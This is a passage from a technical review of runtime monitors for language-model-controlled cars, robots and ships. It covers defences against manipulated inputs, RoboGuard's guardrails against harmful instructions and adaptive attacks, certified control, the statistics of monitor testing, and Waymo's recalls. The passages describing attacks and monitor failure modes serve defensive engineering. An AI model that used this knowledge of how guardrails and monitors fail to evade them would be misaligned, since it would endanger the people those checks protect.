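A monitor can detect some shared errors by asking about both a claim and its opposite. If a judge accepts both "the gap is more than 20 metres" and "the gap is less than 20 metres", it must be wrong about at least one of them, even if the actual gap is unknown. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. None of the claims were about live traffic, so the percentages may not apply to driving.

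### Limiting the effect of manipulated inputs

Spoken, written or visual inputs can misdirect language-model components, as the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) documents for robots. Safety instructions in the prompt reduce the risk but do not remove it, so the vehicle also needs limits that the model cannot change.

One such limit separates commands from observations. The car can accept commands only from the passenger's app or the operator's console, and treat everything its cameras and microphones pick up as information about the scene. Software outside the model prevents observations from changing the destination, the permitted actions or the safety rules. Labeling the two kinds of input in the prompt is not enough, because the language model may process them together. As with hints to a planner, observations should only be able to make the car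 more cautious. A false observation then cannot send the car through a red light, though it can still make it stop in a bad place.

A fixed list of actions limits what a misdirected model can request. In SanDRA, for example, software can discard any answer that isn't one of the 12 listed manoeuvres. Each listed action still needs a check against the current scene. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff.

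The vehicle should also authenticate its inputs. Digital signatures on commands, map updates and sensor readings show who or what sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. They do not show that the content is true, because a signed camera image can accurately record a misleading scene.

The monitor is safest if it never reads untrusted text. SanDRA's reachability check meets this condition because it uses only positions, speeds and a manoeuvre from the list. The judges tested by Yu and colleagues read Alpamayo's written explanation, so an input that distorts the explanation could also affect the judge. Translating the explanation into a fixed list of actions first would block most of that influence, but the monitor that worked this way missed most of the mismatches.

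### How RoboGuard writes and enforces its rules

Some rules depend on what is nearby. "Do not harm anyone" has different consequences in an empty corridor and in a crowded workshop, and engineers cannot write out every case in advance. RoboGuard, described by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model to work out the consequences but keeps that model away from the user's instructions. It works in these steps:

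1. Before the robot starts, an engineer writes general rules and lists the actions the robot can take. The main tests used three rules, which were to respect privacy, avoid harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas.
2. While the robot runs, its sensors build a map of places, objects and the connections between them.
3. The shielded language model receives the rules, the list of actions and the map. It reasons through each rule in writing and produces constraints in temporal logic.
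4. Software turns the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads the planned actions.
5. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it.

Suppose the map contains a construction area, and the shielded model writes this constraint:

```
G ( not goto(construction_area) )
```

The robot's planner, a separate language model, proposes going to the lobby, then the construction area, then the car park. The automaton stays in its safe state after the first action and moves to a violated state after the second. No later action can undo the violation, so the automaton rejects the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the replacement plan as staying as close to the original as safety permits, but their printed algorithm returns either the whole proposed plan or only the safety constraints.

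A proof guarantees that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes, but it does not show that the constraints themselves are correct. If the shielded model misses a construction area, the automaton will enforce an incomplete set of rules.

In simulation, the researchers tried 70 harmful instructions in each of three types of environment. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5% under the strongest attack prepared without access to it. The share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's constraints and map. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. The failures occurred when the shielded model wrote the wrong constraints or left one out, for example because it did not classify a hammer as a potential weapon.

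The written reasoning in step 3 reduced the number of successful attacks. In a separate test in an office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.8% when the model wrote its constraints without reasoning first. When its answers were also more random, 25.7% succeeded. The automaton was equally reliable in all three versions, so the difference came from the quality of the constraints.

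The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal. It blocked all 35 harmful instructions, though a true failure rate of 8% could produce the same result. A small ground robot can usually stop and wait while a language model works out new constraints, but a car in moving traffic usually can't. On a road, RoboGuard would therefore suit the choice of a route or destination better than the choice of a manoeuvre. Ravichandran and colleagues note that this kind of logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on the vehicle's dynamics.

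RoboGuard's shielded model is also not fully independent of the planner, because both ran on GPT-4o and used the same map. Shielding keeps malicious instructions away from the guard, but it doesn't help if GPT-4o misses the same hazard in both roles or if the map omits a person. The map also reaches the shielded model as text, so a vehicle maker should restrict the map's labels to a fixed vocabulary.

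### Certified control

RoboGuard relies on a language model to produce the right rules. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that avoids this by requiring the driving system to justify each action with sensor readings. The monitor does not interpret the scene itself. Before each action, the driving system sends it a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings, so the driving system can choose which ones to include but cannot alter them. Like Sha's sorting example, the design relies on the principle that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

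In their main example, the proposed action is to continue straight ahead, and the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled to that position without hitting anything on the way. The monitor checks three conditions:

```
distance:  every point is at least one stopping distance away
spread:    the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section
density:   no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size
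```

If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked some of the beams.

This division of work is useful in snow. Snowflakes reflect the laser, so a monitor that reads the raw lidar data needs complicated software to ignore them. In certified control, the driving system filters out the snow, and the monitor only checks whether the remaining points still cover the lane. When researchers dropped confetti in front of a one-tenth-scale car to imitate snow, the monitor correctly let it continue. They then made the driving software mistake thin plastic cables, representing fallen branches, for snow. The software removed those points, which left a gap in the evidence, and the monitor rejected the action.

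The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the driving software and its libraries, and the researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. Any program could assemble the certificate, including one that works with a VLA, because the monitor does not rely on that program being correct. A bug or a manipulated input in that program could cause a needless stop but could not hide a large obstacle that the lidar had measured correctly. The experiments did not include a language model.

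The guarantee depends heavily on the permitted gap. An earlier version, Chow, Richmond and colleagues' *Certified Control*, gives a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, the same setting rules out only obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, so the monitor would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. A smaller gap would fix this, but the certificate would need more points and take longer to check. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

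Camera evidence is weaker because a pixel does not show that the space in front of it is empty. Chow and colleagues built a second certificate, for lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and matched to bright lines in the signed image. On recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several lane-detection errors but also rejected correct lines where the markings were faded or hidden behind queuing cars. Each check took 0.18 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 metres.

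Lines that look like lane markings in an image may not be on the road. In one dashcam recording, a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a band of reflected sunlight for a lane marking. The monitor's lane-shape check rejected that image. Because other false markings might pass this check, the researchers added lidar points to the certificate to show that the markings lie on the ground. But the driving system also calculated where the ground was, and the monitor could not check that calculation.

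It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond distances and shapes. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes the method's use for recognising signs and objects as uncertain. For example, lidar points cannot prove that a person in the road is a police officer.

### A monitor with its own sensors

With certified control, engineers no longer have to trust the driving software, but they still have to trust the sensors. If the lidar gives false readings, the certificate will contain signed but false evidence. A monitor with its own sensor could still detect an obstacle that the lidar missed.

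Jackson and colleagues decided against giving the monitor its own simple perception software. They argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and that a monitor that interprets the scene itself can't do all three. If it brakes for a few nearby lidar reflections, it will stop for snow, but if it waits for many, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

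Bansal and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Their safety layer interprets lidar data with an algorithm that is simple enough for a proof, but it usually stopped the vehicle for an obstacle beside the lane when it didn't have the neural network's lane data. The proof also assumes that the lidar works.

A separate sensor can still fail to cover the main sensor's weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart with a lidar monitor that was meant to detect objects in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar either missed an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance poorly. The problem had not appeared in simulation.

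| Situation | Certified control | Monitor with its own sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The driving model misses an obstacle | Rejects the action if the obstacle is larger than the permitted gaps | Raises an alarm if its own sensor and software detect the obstacle |
| The main sensor gives false readings | Can accept false evidence | Can still raise an alarm |
| Snow | The driving system filters it out, and the monitor checks the remaining points | The monitor has to filter it out or may brake for it |
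| Typical false alarm | The driving system fails to assemble evidence for a safe action | The monitor treats a harmless object as a hazard |
| Software to verify | A short check | The check and the software that interprets the sensor data |

Engineers can combine the two designs. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own lidar and having the driving system send only a list of directions to check. The monitor then checks its own readings in those directions without interpreting the whole scene. This protects against a broken or dirty main sensor. It offers less protection against thick fog, which can blind both lidars, so a radar would be a better second sensor in fog.

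## Testing whether the monitor prevents harm

A vehicle can detect a danger and still fail to avoid it. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because on faster roads they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A test that counted only detections would have passed those cars. To find out whether a monitor prevents harm, engineers have to compare outcomes with and without it.

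### A test procedure

1. Write down what counts as harm before running any tests.
2. Choose the scenarios, and inject a fault into some of them at a known moment.
3. Run each scenario without the monitor, then with a silent monitor whose alarms change nothing, and then with the monitor controlling the switch.
4. Record when the fault begins, when the alarm comes, when the fallback acts and when any harm occurs.
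5. Compare the runs scenario by scenario.

The definition of harm should include harm caused by stopping. If it covers only what the car hits, a monitor that brakes too often will score well, even though braking can cause a rear-end collision, strand a passenger on a level crossing or block an ambulance. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car, an incident that would not appear in crash statistics.

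To inject a fault, a tester might erase a pedestrian from the camera images, replace the model's path with one that hits the kerb, delay the model's output by two seconds or load an outdated map. Faults that represent sensor failures should enter at the sensor. If the tester deletes the pedestrian only from the planner's list of objects, a monitor with its own list will catch the error, but a dirty lens might remove the pedestrian from both lists.

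Real incidents are a good source of test scenarios. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A tester can recreate this by driving a van between the car and the officer.

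The tester also needs a record of the true situation that is separate from the monitor's data. A literature review, *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. A hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, but an outdated map shows the aisle as free. A monitor that uses the map will approve the movement, and a tester who judges safety from the same map will count the approval as correct.

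The silent run shows what would have happened after the alarm if nothing had intervened. If the alarm comes at 4.5 seconds and the crash at 6, the lead time is 1.5 seconds, just enough for the car in the earlier braking example, which needed at least 1.16 seconds. An average lead time can be misleading. Warnings of 0.2 and 9.8 seconds average five seconds, but the shorter one is useless. The number of alarms that left enough time for the fallback is a better measure.

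A language model's answers can vary between identical runs, so a crash might disappear by chance when the tester switches the monitor on. The tester can fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, or run the test several times with and without the monitor and compare the crash rates.

Suppose a team tests 200 scenarios and gets these results:

| | Harm with the monitor | No harm with the monitor |
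|---|---|---|
| Harm without the monitor | 14 | 30 |
| No harm without the monitor | 6 | 150 |

The number of harmful scenarios fell from 44 to 20, but the monitor also caused harm in six scenarios that had been safe, which the totals alone don't show. Engineers should examine those six individually because they might all involve the same mistake, such as braking for a bridge shadow.

### Detection, false-alarm and timing rates

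The review by Or defines rates for the decisions a monitor makes about each proposed action. In plain terms, three of them are:

```
detection rate    =  unsafe proposals stopped or changed / all unsafe proposals

in-time rate      =  unsafe proposals stopped or changed before it is too late
                     / all unsafe proposals

false-alarm rate  =  safe proposals stopped or changed / all safe proposals
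```

Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, 40 of them unsafe. The monitor intervenes on 36 of the 40, a detection rate of 90%, but it intervenes in time on only 28 of the 40, an in-time rate of 70%. The in-time rate matters more for preventing harm than the detection rate. The monitor also interrupts 48 of the 960 safe proposals, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The in-time rate depends on the deadline for an alarm. The review sets this deadline at the last moment before the machine physically commits to the action, and lists how to define that moment on different machines as an open problem. For a car, the sensible deadline is the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed, because an alarm may arrive before the car has carried out a command but when it no longer has room to brake.

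The review lists five possible decisions: authorise, modify, block, fall back, or escalate to a person. Its formulas count modifying, blocking and escalating as interventions, but not falling back. Read literally, they would give a detection rate of zero to a Simplex monitor that correctly switched to its fallback every time. This is probably an oversight, and testers should count the switch as an intervention.

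A fourth measure averages how badly the final actions violate each constraint after the monitor has intervened. It distinguishes a car that stops ten centimetres past a line from one that stops ten metres past it. But the average covers every proposal and every constraint, so a single severe violation barely changes it. With 1,000 proposals and ten constraints, if the only violation has size 1, the score is 0.0001. Testers should therefore report the worst violation as well.

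### Why replaying recorded drives is not enough

A recorded drive can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not whether acting on the alarm would have helped. If the car had braked or steered differently, other road users might have behaved differently too, and the recording contains only what they actually did.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with another car 25 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the monitor makes the front car brake at 6 metres per second squared. The front car did not brake in the recording, so the follower keeps going at 20 metres per second and hits it after 2.9 seconds. A real driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would avoid the crash, stopping at least five metres short.

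A replay can also hide harm that the monitor causes. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb while the original car drove past. If the monitor makes the car slow down, a real pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross, but the recorded one stays at the kerb and the intervention looks harmless.

Another problem is that the recorded camera images show the wrong view after an intervention, because the car is no longer where the recording car was. If the test continues with those images, the model's later outputs won't match the car's position.

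Waymo calls replay "insufficient" for similar reasons and uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car. This solves the problem only to the extent that simulated road users behave like real ones. If every simulated driver leaves a generous gap and reacts immediately, the test will underestimate the rear-end collisions that sudden braking causes. Engineers can vary those reactions and repeat the most important scenarios on a test track with dummies and remotely controlled vehicles.

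Recordings of real drives are still useful for measuring false alarms, because the tester needs only the monitor's first response to each ordinary situation. They also include odd shadows, dirty lenses and badly parked lorries that a simulator may lack.

### How often a good monitor raises false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per check can be intolerable per hour. Suppose a monitor runs five checks a second and wrongly rejects 0.01% of safe outputs:

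```
5 × 3,600        =  18,000 checks an hour
18,000 × 0.0001  =  1.8 false alarms an hour
```

A robotaxi that drove ten hours a day would have 18 unnecessary interventions in that time. Passengers may not notice if each one is a request for a new plan, but they and the drivers behind them would probably object to 18 emergency stops. To have only one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor would need an error rate of about 0.00006% per check.

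Errors in successive checks are usually related, so alarms may come in clusters. A road sign that resembles an obstacle might trigger ten alarms in two seconds, but the car would stop only once. Testers should therefore also count separate interventions per hour or per kilometre.

The anomaly detectors described earlier use thresholds set so that about 5% of ordinary observations exceed them. At five checks a second, that is about 900 false alarms an hour. Such a detector can trigger a closer check by a slower model, but it cannot be allowed to stop the car by itself.

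Most alarms will be false if dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose the model produces one dangerous output in 1,000 hours and the monitor always catches it. At 1.8 false alarms an hour, the monitor will also raise 1,800 false alarms in that time. An operator who responds to all of them will soon expect every alarm to be false.

### How little thirty safe runs prove

Set-based checking kept SanDRA free of collisions in 30 motorway runs per setting. To find out how high the true collision rate could still be, suppose each run has a chance *p* of a collision and the runs are independent. The chance of 30 safe runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

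```
(1 − p)³⁰  =  0.05
p          =  1 − 0.05^(1/30)  =  0.095
```

A system that crashed in almost one run in ten could still pass this test one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates this upper limit on the crash rate, giving 10% here. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 safe runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

Repeated seeds weaken the result further. If a tester runs the same scenario with the same seed three times, and the model's answers don't vary, the second and third runs add nothing. Changing the seed helps, but the runs still share the same road and starting positions. SanDRA's 30 runs came from ten starting situations with three runs each. A standard correction for such groups is:

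```
effective runs  =  n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)
```

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number per situation, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs that start the same way. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 30 runs are equivalent to 15 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 18%. If the three runs in each situation always end the same way, the 30 runs are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the limit is 26%.

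The numbers are much larger on real roads. In Waymo's comparison data, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. A new system would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human rate.

Fault injection makes the problem manageable because testers can measure how often the monitor misses danger separately from how often the model is dangerous. If a monitor catches all 299 independent injected faults, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults, however rare they are on the road. This result applies only to faults like the injected ones. If testers inject only paths that hit walls, it does not cover a path that hits a pedestrian the sensors missed.

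### Two monitors that lowered the driving score

*Causal Scene Narration* shows why engineers should test the whole vehicle with and without the monitor. The researchers used LMDrive, a driving model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, in the CARLA simulator. They chose 16 routes in eight towns, 12 of them at night, in rain or in dense fog, and ran each version of the system five times on every route. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

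The researchers also tried rewriting the model's text input. LMDrive normally receives separate notes such as "turn left" and "watch out for pedestrians". The researchers connected these in new prompts, such as an instruction to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian five metres to the right. The distances came directly from the simulator.

The table gives the results for a fine-tuned version of LMDrive, the only one tested with both monitors. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and an offence score of 1 means no offences.

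| Configuration | Driving score | Route completed | Offence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.5 ± 3.3 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| Time-to-collision monitor | 22.0 ± 4.1 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| Direction-conflict monitor | 33.2 ± 1.4 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| Rewritten prompts | 40.5 ± 3.8 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| Rewritten prompts and direction-conflict monitor | 35.7 ± 1.4 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The time-to-collision monitor divides the gap to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes hard if the result is below two seconds. It often braked unnecessarily, and the car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator ended the run because the car was blocked. The offence score also got worse, so the car made less progress without driving more safely by the benchmark's measure.

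Two seconds is a standard threshold for collision warnings, but a fixed threshold suits only some speeds. A car that approaches a stationary queue at 10 metres per second and plans to brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can wait until it is 1.67 seconds away. A monitor with a two-second threshold would make an emergency stop before the car began to brake normally. At 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared must start braking when it is 2.5 seconds away, so the same monitor would act too late. The safe-distance formulas described earlier avoid these errors because they account for speed and braking ability.

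The direction-conflict monitor had two rules. When the route called for a turn, the end of the model's planned path had to point at least 20 degrees to the correct side before the car reached the junction. If the model applied the accelerator, the car had to start moving within about 1.5 seconds. If either rule was broken, CARLA's rule-based planner took over for at least one second.

Neither rule fired in 96 logged runs, yet adding the monitor lowered the driving score from 40.5 to 35.7 with the rewritten prompts. The paper attributes the loss to the software around the monitor, which limited steering to 80% of its range and the accelerator to 90%, even when the monitor had raised no alarm. The original prompts rarely led to steering sharp enough to reach the limit. With the rewritten prompts, the model steered sharply around hazards, and the limit restricted those manoeuvres.

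This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination and did not test it directly by running the system without the steering limit. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and combining them gives a loss of about 1 to 9 points.

The five repetitions used the same 16 routes, so the intervals may be a poor guide to results on other roads. The paper did compare results route by route, but to test whether the connecting words in the new prompts helped beyond the added facts. On the original LMDrive, the connecting words raised the average score by 4 points but lowered the score on seven of the 16 routes. When the researchers allowed for variation between routes, the interval ran from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 13. The monitor's effect could vary just as much from route to route.

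The direction-conflict monitor raised no alarms in 96 runs, which is also hard to interpret. The model completed less than half of the average route, so it was clearly failing in ways that the two rules did not cover. As printed, the direction rule should also fire when a car has received a turn command but is still driving straight towards the junction, so the lack of alarms is surprising unless the command always came at the last moment. The paper reports no test in which someone deliberately made the model turn the wrong way. Such a test would have shown whether the monitor could fire at all.

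A team can catch both problems with two extra tests. The first checks that the monitor works by injecting a fault it must detect. The second runs the vehicle with all of the monitor's software installed but its rules switched off, so any change in the driving must come from the wrapper and not from the monitor's decisions. Both tests need repeating when the model or its prompts change, because the same wrapper did no visible harm to the weaker version of LMDrive but probably harmed the better one.

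### What published studies measure

Results from studies of these systems are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. Or's review lists examples from robotics. OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, had a task success rate 16.5 percentage points higher than an earlier model's. EvoVLA reduced one kind of hallucination from 38.5% to 14.8%, and RB-VLA cut response time by up to a factor of five. None of these figures measures how likely a monitor is to make the right decision about a proposed action. Task success doesn't measure safety either, because a robot can fail a task safely by standing still or knock somebody over while completing it.

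Studies of monitors come closer, but most still leave out part of what is needed to judge whether the monitor prevents harm.

| Study | Detections and false alarms | Timing | Same system with and without the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Scene Narration* | Counts alarms for one monitor only | No lead times | Yes |
| SanDRA | Counts rejections, without separating right from wrong | Running times | No, the comparison is with another driving system |
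| *Drive the Thoughts* | Both | Running times, no lead times | No, the alarms did not affect the driving |
| RoboGuard | Unsafe plans carried out and safe tasks completed | Checks the plan before the robot moves | Yes |
| *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework* | Both | Compares early and late detection | Yes |

Tsai and Hariri's mission-level study comes closest to a complete test. It followed each mission to its end, so it exposed failed recoveries that a study of detection alone would have missed. But it cannot show how well the monitor would catch a language model's mistakes, because none of the commands came from a language model.

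### What Waymo's crash data can and cannot show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and about 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The comparison uses police reports and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. It covers surface streets and leaves freeways out of the human figures.

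This is strong evidence that the whole system is safer than the average human driver on those streets, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the validation layer. Suppose one company's driving model produces a harmful plan every 10,000 miles and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. Another company's model produces one every million miles and its monitor misses one in ten. Both cars cause harm once every ten million miles, although the second monitor misses harmful plans at a hundred times the rate of the first.

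The crash types provide weak evidence about harm from unnecessary braking. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it, at 88 compared with 169. False alarms could explain some of the gap between these reductions, but so could inattentive drivers who hit a Waymo car that had braked for a good reason. Waymo's totals include crashes regardless of fault and do not separate these cases.

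To evaluate the onboard layer that checks a driving model, outsiders would need its intervention, false-alarm and miss rates. Waymo's safety data do not include these rates, and no car or robotaxi maker appears to have published an intervention rate or a miss rate for its layer.

### The construction-zone recalls

Recalls reveal some failures that no onboard safeguard stopped. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

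The report attributes this behaviour to giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open which fault occurred in which event, and the two faults have different implications for a monitor. If the car failed to recognise the zone, a monitor that relied on the same perception software would probably have missed it too. If the car recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, a rule against entering closed lanes could have blocked the plan, but the car would then have needed another way to avoid that hazard.

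The form's separate field for the cause was blank both in the version that NHTSA received on June 17 and in the amended version of July 2, after Waymo had updated the software. Neither version mentions the validation layer or a language model. The public therefore cannot tell whether the layer had a rule about closed lanes, whether it made the same mistake as the driving model, or whether it raised an alarm too late. The recall shows that nothing on board kept these 13 cars out. The layer may have stopped other cars, but successful interventions don't lead to recalls, so the recall can't be used to count them.

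Waymo's remedy made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the affected cars had the new software by June 29. But eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country and issued a second recall, but was still working on the remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

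In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known school-bus violations happened after the company said it had deployed it. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed.

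The counts alone do not rule out that either remedy helped. There were 13 construction-zone events before the June update and at least 11 after it, but if the cars drove three times as many freeway miles afterwards, the rate fell by more than half. Waymo could answer much of the question by recreating the 24 events in its simulator and running each with the old and new software, and with the validation layer on and off.

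## Aircraft, trains and ships

A car in difficulty can usually stop within a few metres. Ships, trains and aircraft need much more room to recover from a bad decision, so their monitors have to raise the alarm much further ahead. The table compares them using round figures. Stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), as before. An aeroplane banked at an angle *φ* turns with a radius of *v*²/(*g*·tan *φ*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s².

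| Vehicle | Speed | Simplest escape | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7.7 m/s | Brake at 6 m/s² | 5 m | 1.3 s |
| Cargo ship | 7.7 m/s (15 knots) | Reverse the engines and slow at 0.02 m/s² | 1,480 m | 6.4 min |
| Train | 40 m/s | Brake at 0.7 m/s² | 1,140 m | 57 s |
| Fixed-wing drone | 20 m/s | Make a quarter-turn at a 30° bank | 71 m | 5.6 s |

The ship moves no faster than the car but needs 300 times the distance to stop. On open water, other ships are visible from far away, which often leaves several minutes to decide. Once stopped, the ship drifts with the wind and current unless thrusters hold it in place. A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so it has to brake in time. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback has to be a safe path, such as a circle or a route to a runway. A multirotor drone can hover, but only until its battery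 runs low.

### Semantic Lookout

At sea, a VLM may be fast enough to choose the fallback itself. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, a system built for the interval between an alarm and a remote operator taking control. The paper cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take over. Conventional collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, so it does not recognise that a flag means divers are in the water.

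The system works in these steps:

1. An anomaly detector adapted from AESOP raises an alarm when a scene looks unusual.
2. A neural network marks the water in the camera image. Software draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of anything else.
3. Up to 15 of the remaining paths appear on the image as numbered lines. The number 0 means "hold position".
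4. The VLM receives this image and returns one number, with a short description of the hazard and its implications.
5. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

If the VLM's answer is late or invalid, or if no path passes the check, the vessel holds its position and the system notifies the operator. The VLM cannot create a course or change the voyage plan.

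Checking the paths before the VLM chooses one saves time afterwards, but the check can go out of date. The software sets the paths at the moment of the alarm, and the published algorithm does not check the chosen path again. If a kayak moved onto that path while the VLM was still generating its answer, only the operator could prevent a collision.

The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The fires and signs came from an AI image editor. Another language model compared the VLMs' descriptions with correct ones and scored them from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. The models rarely missed a fire, but 64% of the answers about diver's flags were in the worst quarter of all answers.

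Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every path they found acceptable and the one they thought best. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it, and up to three could count as best. For comparison, the researchers applied fixed rules to the same paths without considering what the scene meant.

| Method | Choice acceptable to people | Choice among people's best | Time per answer |
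|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 6.7 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard (right) | 50% | 13% | almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | almost none |

The GPT-5 figures use the majority choice from three answers, whereas the system on the vessel queries the model only once. GPT-5's advantage over the fixed rules is also uncertain. It made a choice that people found acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes, compared with 20 for the starboard rule, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52% to 80% and 35% to 65%). GPT-5 with low reasoning was the best of 21 model settings on these scenes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

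For the ten fire scenes, the researchers calculated that one minute on GPT-5's chosen path would take the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire. Keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer, and following the starboard rule 2.9 metres closer. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounted for more than half of GPT-5's total. All the available paths led forwards, so the vessel could not back away. Doing so at 1 knot would have taken it up to 31 metres further from the fire.

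The field test used a five-metre research vessel and consisted of five runs with a diver's flag in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. GPT-5, on a different setting, took about 30 seconds to answer. The vessel then followed the chosen path, and all five operators took over and docked safely, although three had never driven a boat.

The test shows that the components work together on real hardware, but it leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. Someone raised the alarm by hand, and under the test protocol the operators went to the controls only after the vessel had started its manoeuvre. In practice, an answer that takes 30 seconds might arrive after the operator has taken over.

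The researchers tested the anomaly detector separately. It flagged all ten artificial anomalies and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. It can process an image every one or two seconds, so it would flag between 70 and 140 ordinary images an hour. Even if these came in clusters, an operator supervising several vessels would have to handle many false alarms.

### CORALL and the collision regulations

Ships must also follow the international collision regulations, known as COLREGs. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. The rules require action "in ample time" but do not specify how much time that is.

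Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, in *CORALL*, use GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to apply these rules. Once a second, the model receives each nearby ship's distance and bearing, how close the two ships will pass, and when. It also receives a risk score:

```
risk  =  (passing distance + time left + current distance) / 3

passing distance:   1 below 0.2 nautical miles,  0 above 0.5
time left:          1 below 1 minute,            0 above 4 minutes
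current distance:   1 below 0.1 nautical miles,  0 above 0.3
```

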